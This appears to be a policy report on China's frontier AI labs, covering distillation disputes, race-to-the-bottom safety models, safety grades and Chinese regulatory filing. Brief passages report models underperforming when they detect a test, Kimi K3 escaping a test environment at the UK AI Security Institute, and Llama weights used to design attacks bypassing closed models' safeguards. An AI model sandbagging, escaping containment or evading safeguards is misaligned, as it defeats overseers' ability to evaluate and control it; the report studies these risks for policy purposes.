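| Total experts | 256 | 384 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |

Moonshot ran its own experiments before each change. It found that a model with DeepSeek's ratio of total to active experts needed 1.15 times as many operations as one with K2's ratio to reach the same error. Doubling the attention heads reduced the error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but would have increased the computation needed to answer questions about a 128,000-token text by 83%.

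Lambert thinks the labs are unlikely to converge on a single base model while models keep improving steadily, because each lab has to keep fitting its model to its own hardware, data and software. Zhipu's experience supports him. Its paper *GLM-5* reports that DeepSeek chose its number of attention heads to suit Nvidia's H800 chip and that the number is wrong for other hardware. Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven makes of Chinese chip and cut the number of heads by a third.

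That reasoning also weakens his argument about costs. If a design has to fit each lab's own chips, other labs can use a published result to decide where to look, but they still have to rerun some of the experiments.

### What publication leaves out

ByteDance, the company with the most compute, shares the least about its main models and sells its leading Doubao models only as a service. It gives other labs useful tools, including verl, an open software library for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. But it keeps most of what it learns from its largest experiments private. Alibaba has kept many of its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others, according to Epoch AI. China's 2026 controls on exporting models could also affect what labs release.

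Companies also copy open tools, improve them and keep the improved versions private. Lambert says this will probably have to stop for the open system to work as he describes. His main example is large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, for which no fully open recipe exists. This gap is serious because leading developers now spend much of their compute on post-training.

American labs can read the same papers and learn from them. The clearest case is DeepSeek's GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute. Meta's researchers built on it, and OpenAI research lead Jerry Tworek said it had "in a large way accelerated" such research at most American labs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). Lambert is probably right that labs months ahead usually learn less, but they sometimes learn a great deal, as they did from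 GRPO. When that happens, publication saves Chinese labs money without bringing them any closer to the American labs.

Publication doesn't give anyone more chips for a single run either. According to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues in its Kimi K3 report that open developers have improved post-training quickly while most of their models have stayed near a trillion parameters, and that the gap to the best closed models will widen unless they scale up pre-training too. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104.2 billion of them for each token, more than twice as many as DeepSeek's largest V4 model. A competitor can copy K3's design from the report but still needs the chips to train a model that size.

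Better methods can partly make up for missing chips. Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the company credits two published changes to the model's architecture, a sparser mixture-of-experts design, and better training and data recipes. A lab that copied the whole improvement would gain about 4.3 months, at the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute. Few labs could copy all of it, since K3's gains came partly from its data.

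### Distillation from American models

The labs also learn from American models through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a former Alibaba engineer said the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The stronger model can also grade another model's answers or write out its reasoning step by step. Several Chinese labs can learn the same skills from one American model without talking to each other.

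Chinese labs can distil from each other's open-weight models even more easily than from closed American ones. An open-weight model gives developers the probability of every possible next token, while an American company's online service usually returns only the finished text, which gives them less information to train on.

American companies made most of their accusations in 2026. In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work and that of other American labs, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It said it had used internet addresses and account data to trace the accounts to the labs, and in DeepSeek's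 case to particular researchers. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Google DeepMind has also reported distillation attacks, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. In April, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began sharing information about such attempts.

The accusations grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a notable share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This may be a sign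 of distillation, but a model can also pick up the name from internet text.

The Business Times reported that by September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign by more than 15,000 users to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot.

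### The denials

Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. Several researchers also said in July that the evidence against the company was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's February accusation when Liu reported it.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese models' outputs, according to the headline of AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). At talks with American officials in Chengdu that month,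 Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters.

Anthropic and Moonshot are partly addressing different questions. Distillation is legal and common, and American labs use it on their own models. Anthropic objects to the false accounts and to developers breaking its terms of service. Moonshot's denial is about where K3's performance came from, so the denial could be largely true even if some Moonshot staff did collect answers from Claude.

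### How much distillation helps

Anthropic's February figures allow a rough comparison of what each lab could have collected. Epoch AI uses an assumption of about 10,000 tokens per exchange:

| Lab | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion |

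Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. MiniMax allegedly collected more than 30 times that amount from Claude, and Epoch AI agrees with Lambert that data on this scale could noticeably improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's alleged amount is less than half of the 4 billion, so Claude's answers probably explain little of its progress. The token count may understate DeepSeek's benefit, because Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and OpenAI's accusation concerns models other than Claude.

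Distillation copies only some of a model's ability. In Epoch AI's comparison of R1 with smaller Qwen models distilled from it, R1 scored 79.8% on competition mathematics problems. The Qwen model closest to it in size scored 72.6%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it, partly because a lab still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. A fourfold saving would be worth 6.5 months at the Institute for Progress's rate, which matches the institute's own estimate. But both organisations rely on thin evidence, some of it from the same R1 experiments, so their agreement is weak support. Brookings calls distillation "likely only a partial factor" and points to real innovations in the Chinese labs' papers.

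American efforts to block distillation may provide better evidence. Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Chinese labs then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to anonymous sources cited in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The sources said Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash relied heavily on Astra's outputs, but nobody has published technical evidence for this.

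If the blocks on distillation hold and distillation is worth six months or more, Chinese releases should fall noticeably further behind in 2027. The American limits on renting chips took effect the same autumn, so it will be hard to tell whether the blocks or the limits caused a delay. Zhipu's planned GLM-5.5 is already late, and a source blames both. In late November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three to four times its size.

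## Whether more competing labs make a race more dangerous

China's labs share good methods by publishing them, but they still compete to release the next model. This competition becomes a race when developers gain by finishing first and can move faster by doing less safety work. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and training it to behave as intended. A lab that skips a month of this work can release a month earlier and keep all the benefit of the earlier release, while a serious accident would harm everyone.

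If every extra competitor makes skipping safety work more tempting, China's seven frontier developers may be more dangerous than one merged lab. But seven labs that divide the country's chips each train a smaller model than a merged lab could.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how much safety competing teams would give up to build a powerful AI first. Their model has four parts:

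- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after any disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* stands for enmity. It is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

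The value of *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If *µ* is 1, a reckless team with no skill ties with a completely safe team of the highest skill. If *µ* is 8, dropping every precaution makes up for only an eighth of the gap between the lowest and highest skill.

The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so all choose the same *s*. Take *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, and suppose one team cuts its safety by 0.01:

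1. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ *µ*, or one percentage point, however many teams there are.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). Taking the win from a rival therefore gains *s* × *e*, or half of *s*, and the cut is worth 0.005*s*.
3. The cut also makes a disaster one percentage point more likely whenever the team would have won anyway. That happens one time in *n*, so the cost is 0.01 ÷ *n*.
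4. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if the result is above 1.

The formula gives a safety level of 1 with two teams, so nobody cuts corners, and 0.29 with seven, so the winner causes a disaster 71% of the time. Adding a team doesn't change the reward for recklessness, but it makes each team less likely to win, and only the winner's recklessness does harm.

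Teams may also know more than this. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks because they can't win otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team only has to stay out of reach of the second, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. Extra teams shrink that lead. The average gap between the top two is *µ* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is a third of *µ* with two teams and an eighth with seven. With *e* = 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

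| What teams know | 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 7 teams, *µ* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 8 | 7 teams, *µ* = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 78% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 75% | 6.1% | 19% |

Seven teams are much more dangerous than two when risk-taking can make up for any lack of skill. When skill matters more, extra teams can reduce the risk. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones cut corners, and with seven teams the winner is rarely weak. But adding more teams can also reverse this benefit. At *µ* = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams, 4.0% with five and 12.5% with seven.

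These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real labs. The model also doesn't include when the AI is built. Some team always builds it, and adding a team doesn't reduce the chips available to the others, so the model can't show whether dividing a country's compute would delay the danger.

### Races that depend partly on luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states for a dangerous technology. The state with the higher score is only more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness, *m*, determines how much more likely. A state that scores 0.1 above its rival wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5 and 88% when *m* is 20.

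Cutting safety helps a lab less when luck plays a larger part, so less decisive races are usually safer. Luck also changes the effect of information. Rivals that learn each other's capability can relax if they are far apart, but both cut safety sharply if they are almost level. In the main example, open knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below.

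One historical case is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. The case is good evidence that a state can race against a rival it has misjudged, but the number of missiles is little help in judging how carefully the Americans built them.

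The model has only two states, so it can't show what adding a third would change. In one extension, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, and both sides then choose less safety because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. Several labs in one country that all release powerful models are in a similar position.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

China's labs have to share a limited number of chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this situation, with firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of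 Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. American limits on chips would therefore slow China's labs in either case, but would make them less careful if China has fewer labs than the critical number and safer if it has more. The critical number depends on what firms expect to gain from AGI, which outsiders can't observe.

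The result about safety probably applies to Chinese labs better than the result about speed, because dividing the country's chips among several labs may delay its best model even if every lab hurries.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The period Gan studies starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Delay gives safety researchers more time, but a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the hazard (the accumulated risk of catastrophe) by at least

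*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the rate at which a lab discounts future income, *κ* is how much arriving earlier helps a lab win the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, the required cut is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule bound all three, a cut of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay.

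The required cut rises with the number of labs because each lab counts a smaller share of the total hazard as its own and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Labs | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

A fifth lab changes nothing in this example, because four labs already spend everything on capability research except the 5% that Gan reserves for safety. With these numbers, going from two labs to three matters far more than adding any lab after the fourth.

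Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose *κ* so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The table therefore illustrates how danger can grow with the number of labs, but it isn't an estimate of that danger. Each new lab in Gan's model also adds its own compute, whereas dividing China's chips among more labs would leave each with less.

### How well Chinese labs fit the models

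Chinese labs trail the American frontier by about seven months, so none of them is likely to build the world's first AGI. They can still race for first place in China, where investors pay a great deal for a better model, but a rival's next release can end a lead within months. Winning is therefore less decisive than in the single contest Armstrong and colleagues model, which should reduce the temptation to cut corners on safety.

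Researchers disagree about whether competitors that are behind take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of technology races between states, finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, avoids a risky technology until it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the opposite result. In that experiment, risky moves endangered the player who made them. Much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on other people, so a real lab has even less reason to hold back.

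Chinese labs are also very similar to each other. They use related designs, read each other's reports and can see each other's benchmark scores. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that similar technology makes firms more likely to release AI too early, though firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two profit-seeking firms, finds that evenly matched firms can both choose to pause, but only while their AI is not too far beyond what safety research can handle. After that point they race. Closeness between labs is therefore dangerous mostly when capabilities are already far ahead of safety research.

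Publishing research weakens the race. If every lab published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all the others. Each would then have to take the whole risk into account, and in Gan's example the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 6%.

Chinese labs fall well short of this ideal because they withhold some findings, and competitors need months to use the rest. In Gan's model, a six-month head start raises a lab's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 61%, so labs still have a good reason to hurry.

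Open weights add another risk because anyone can study them for weaknesses. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), programmers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to design attacks that bypassed the safety restrictions of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each additional Chinese lab that publishes the weights of a strong model gives attackers another model to study.

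### More labs or a faster lab

Dividing chips among several labs delays when any Chinese lab would reach a dangerous capability. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, seven equal labs would reach it about nine months later than a merged lab with all their chips. But all seven would reach it at about the same time, and each could have an accident.

As a rough comparison of the two effects, suppose the merged lab would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. In Gan's example, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, and nine months cuts it to about 46%. Each of the seven labs would then have about a 4.7% chance of causing a catastrophe. If their accidents were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 29%, almost three times the merged lab's risk. If all seven would fail together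 because of a shared flaw, the total would stay at 4.7%, so dividing the chips would roughly halve the risk.

Dividing the chips is therefore safer only if the seven labs' combined risk is equivalent to fewer than about 2.2 independent risks. Their similar designs lower that number by making them more likely to fail in the same way, while their separate staff, tests and release decisions raise it. Division looks worse if the compute is shared unevenly, because a leading lab with 35% of it would be only about five months behind a merged lab, and the break-even point would fall to about 1.5.

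The calculation also assumes that competing labs take as much care as a merged one would, which the race models give good reason to doubt. Its estimate of how fast safety research reduces danger comes from Gan's fit to the AI Futures Project's scenario. If the research reduced danger more slowly, the nine months would be worth less.

A merged Chinese lab would also still have American rivals. If we count the five American labs that Epoch AI tracks, a merger would cut the number of teams from 12 to six. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety depends on the enmity between teams multiplied by the number of teams (*e* × *n*), so halving the number of teams would not improve safety if a national project also doubled the enmity.

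### Safety grades for Chinese companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies, including Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators that the institute collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic had the highest overall score.

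| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− | B− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F | B− |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− | B+ |
| **Overall score** | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.47** | **2.66** |

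None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous abilities that would lead a company to add safeguards or stop development. The institute said their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. It called leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

The experts also had little testing to assess. The institute's evidence sheets list no tests of biological or cyber risks for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Zhipu reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, but the institute did not count this as a risk assessment.

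The low grades are partly due to how little the companies disclose. The institute relies mainly on public information and can't verify companies' claims. Zhipu answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. A lab that tested its models carefully but published nothing would get a low grade. The companies did somewhat better on how their models behave than on what they document. Reviewers found Alibaba's results on safety benchmarks stronger than expected, which is why its grade for current harms is well above its grade for risk assessment.

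A shortage of chips could also make testing harder, because safety tests run on the same chips that train models and serve customers. If a typical leading Chinese lab with about 110,000 H100e used 5% of them for safety, as the labs in Gan's model do, that would be 5,500 H100e, or about 0.3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Thorough testing therefore takes a much larger share of a Chinese lab's chips than of OpenAI's, though this doesn't show that any lab has skipped tests to save compute. The labs could share a testing centre to divide the work without merging.

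The grades don't show whether the number of labs matters. American companies also have several strong domestic competitors, yet their scores range from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66 for Anthropic. Mistral, the leading European AI company, has no European rival in the index and scored lowest, at 0.33. Differences in law, money and willingness to publish could explain these scores at least as well as the number of competitors.

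The index's best evidence that competition discourages caution comes from American companies. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. This supports the race models' premise that a company is less willing to slow down when others may overtake it, but it doesn't show whether seven competitors are more dangerous than two.

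### One national project and the concentration of power

Race models treat danger as the risk of an accident. A merged national lab would add the risk that the people in charge of it could gain far too much power. It would have most of the country's training chips, many of its best researchers and a model that no other Chinese lab could compete with. If its AI could do most mental work, the lab's controllers would depend less on officials, engineers and soldiers, whose refusal to cooperate can limit even an authoritarian government.

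*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* describes the view that a monopoly by a responsible developer is better than breakneck competition because it gives society more time to understand and regulate AI. Safety researchers have also argued that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. The case for a single developer depends on that developer being responsible. A careless monopoly could still cause an accident, and the government would find it hard to discipline a lab that its own leaders had created and promoted.

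China's AI companies have some independence from the Communist Party, which a state project could end. Their lobbying helped to soften the 2023 rules on generative AI, some founders still control their firms, and several labs publish weights that anyone can run without permission. This weakens one objection to the concentration argument, that the Party already has so much power over the companies that a merger would change little.

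The same disagreement arises over proposals for a single Western project. Supporters want one well-guarded lab that doesn't have to race domestic rivals. Critics worry about who would control the lab and how anyone else could stop them. Courts, elections and a free press could restrain a Western project, at least until its AI made it easier to ignore them. China has weaker checks, so a national project there would be harder to restrain. But power is already more concentrated in China, so a merger would add less to that concentration.

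Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project working alongside private labs could improve the overall outcome and lead them to be more cautious, if it puts safety ahead of speed. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory could try this, but to influence the leading companies it would need enough chips to build models they took seriously, and a government willing to let it fall behind them.

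## How Chinese regulators oversee many developers

Because Beijing hasn't merged the labs, its regulators must oversee at least seven frontier developers. One argument for a merger is that many labs are harder to oversee than one. A common reply is that the number hardly matters because the Communist Party can give orders to any company in China.

### Why more labs could mean weaker oversight

More labs require more inspectors, because inspectors have to learn each lab's software and procedures before they can test its models properly. Suppose, for illustration, that seven labs each need ten inspectors, five to follow the lab's systems and five to test its models, for a total of 70. A merged lab that released as many models as all seven would need about 40, with five for its systems and 35 for the models. The separate labs would need less than twice as many inspectors, because half of their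 inspectors test models, and merging the labs wouldn't reduce that work. China could easily pay 30 more inspectors, though finding people with the right skills might be harder.

Labs also differ in how well they safeguard their models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, reported that a state-affiliated think tank had tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. But these differences can help a regulator, who can point to the better labs as proof that the others could improve. If China had only one lab, regulators would have no Chinese competitor to compare it with.

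A lab that dislikes a rule may avoid it by launching abroad, selling only to businesses or keeping a model just below a legal threshold. A merged lab could do the same, but with seven labs it is more likely that at least one will. If each lab had a 90% chance of following a rule, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would follow it is only 48% (0.9^7). To raise that to 90%, each lab would need a 98.5% chance of complying. The labs' choices aren't independent, since they answer to the same officials, so the chance that all seven comply is probably higher than 48%.

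One careless lab matters most when labs publish their model weights, because a hacker can download whichever model works best. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in autumn 2026, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

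Even the more careful labs keep releasing stronger models. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. K3.1 Pro still did better than the previous Kimi model, according to The Business Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

### What the Party can order

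The Party has real power over companies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back new models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the first generative AI rules. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but China's economic planning agency, the NDRC, led a security review that reversed the deal.

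An order works only if officials know what to ask for and can check that the company complied. Officials know what they don't want a chatbot to say about politics, and they can check by typing in questions. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes specialists, and some models perform below their ability when they detect a test.

Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that regulators see safety mainly as controlling information and pay comparatively little attention to biological or nuclear misuse. The labs generally treat safety as following government rules, not as research of their own. If the rules leave out a danger, all seven labs may neglect it. A merged lab with the same attitude probably would too, so for such dangers the content of the rules matters more than the number of labs.

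Companies may also not know what the government wants. In July 2026, lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no official pressure to stop publishing weights. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that authorities were considering limits on exports of advanced models, and in October two ministries proposed such limits.

### Filing a model with the CAC

The CAC, China's internet regulator, has the most direct control over AI companies. It requires them to file services that could sway public opinion. In practice, this covers nearly all public chatbots and image generators, and sometimes products meant only for businesses.

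The most detailed account of the procedure is by Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it in the spring of 2024. They described roughly these steps:

1. The company registers its algorithm, describing the service and assessing its own risks. This is largely a formality, and for many products nothing more happens.
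2. If the public can use the product, the company goes through a second and much harder review. It submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. The company creates test accounts so that the CAC's provincial office can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside testers.
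4. If officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.
5. The file goes to the central CAC. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices do their own testing or only forward documents.
6. After approval, the provincial office announces the filing and the central CAC adds it to a national list. Officials stay in touch with the company after launch.

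The test questions have to cover 31 kinds of risk. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, set out the list in February 2024, in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaches of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property |
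| Harm to other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy |
| Poor answers in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

To pass, a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 or more questions. It also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. None of the 31 risks is about a model helping to build weapons or escaping human control.

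Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments, while Sheehan argued that officials turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for 2024. No company formally fails, but a company can spend a long time repeating tests and making adjustments. Sheehan said in 2026 that approval has since become closer to registration, although companies still spend many hours on the tests, mostly on content.

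One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering a full review only for high-risk models. This is direct evidence that the number of filings strains the system. But most of the hundreds of filings come from companies far from the frontier, so merging the seven leading labs would barely reduce the total.

### What the filing system misses

Filing covers services that the Chinese public can use. A lab can train a model and use it for its own research without filing, even though a very capable model could do harm inside the company. Bit Wise also suggested that some companies might launch products abroad first while they waited for approval at home.

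Published weights are another gap in oversight. Officials can make Moonshot change the chatbot it runs in China, but they can't update copies of Kimi on other people's computers. Users can also train a copy further to remove its safeguards, and the CAC tests the modified version only if someone files a service that runs on it.

The public learned about one of Kimi K3's most worrying behaviours from abroad. In August 2026 the model escaped a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It did not try to break into other companies' websites. Chinese officials may have run similar tests in private, but the list of 31 risks did not require such tests.

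### Promises by the companies

Voluntary commitments could fill some of these gaps. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set limits on severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later.

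AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation group METR, lists 12 published policies of this kind, none from a Chinese company. Zhipu still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

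In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed similar commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. The alliance is linked to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, MIIT. Companies repeated the commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not take part. In February 2026, 13 companies signed a separate pledge on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

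DeepSeek's absence in 2025 is weak evidence of how careful it is, because Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and still didn't publish a framework. No inspector checks whether companies keep these pledges, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Each company also has a reason to wait for its competitors to go first, since a lab that publishes strict limits may have to delay a model while the others release theirs.

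Some companies have taken practical steps without a joint promise. Before Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson. Staging the release this way gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers can download the model. It doesn't commit Zhipu to hold back a more dangerous model later, whereas a safety framework with fixed limits would.

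In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered ByteDance's new safety department, and Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reported that the company was expanding its safety tests. ByteDance probably has more compute than any other Chinese developer, so its safety department could matter more than another signed commitment if its staff can delay a release.

### A safety network and many agencies

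China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025. It is a coalition (a "network" in its Chinese name) of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its best-known leaders are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science.

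The China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents China abroad and doesn't test models itself, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). AI Frontiers found that it had no budget or dedicated staff in 2025. Singer and colleagues think that making it a network spared the government from choosing among rival institutions. Beijing has also avoided choosing among the labs. As a result, several organizations test models from several developers, and no single body is responsible for making sure that every frontier model is tested for dangerous abilities.

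Some members do run tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these risks. It also usually publishes results without naming the companies, so customers can't use them to avoid a careless lab, and the lab avoids public embarrassment.

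Responsibility within the government is divided too:

| Body | Role in AI oversight |
| --- | --- |
| CAC | Reviews public AI services and guides TC260's safety framework |
| MIIT | Regulates the industry, runs a database of software flaws and oversees CAICT |
| CNCERT, the cybersecurity emergency team | Warns users and companies about attacks |
| Ministry of State Security | Warns about threats to national security |
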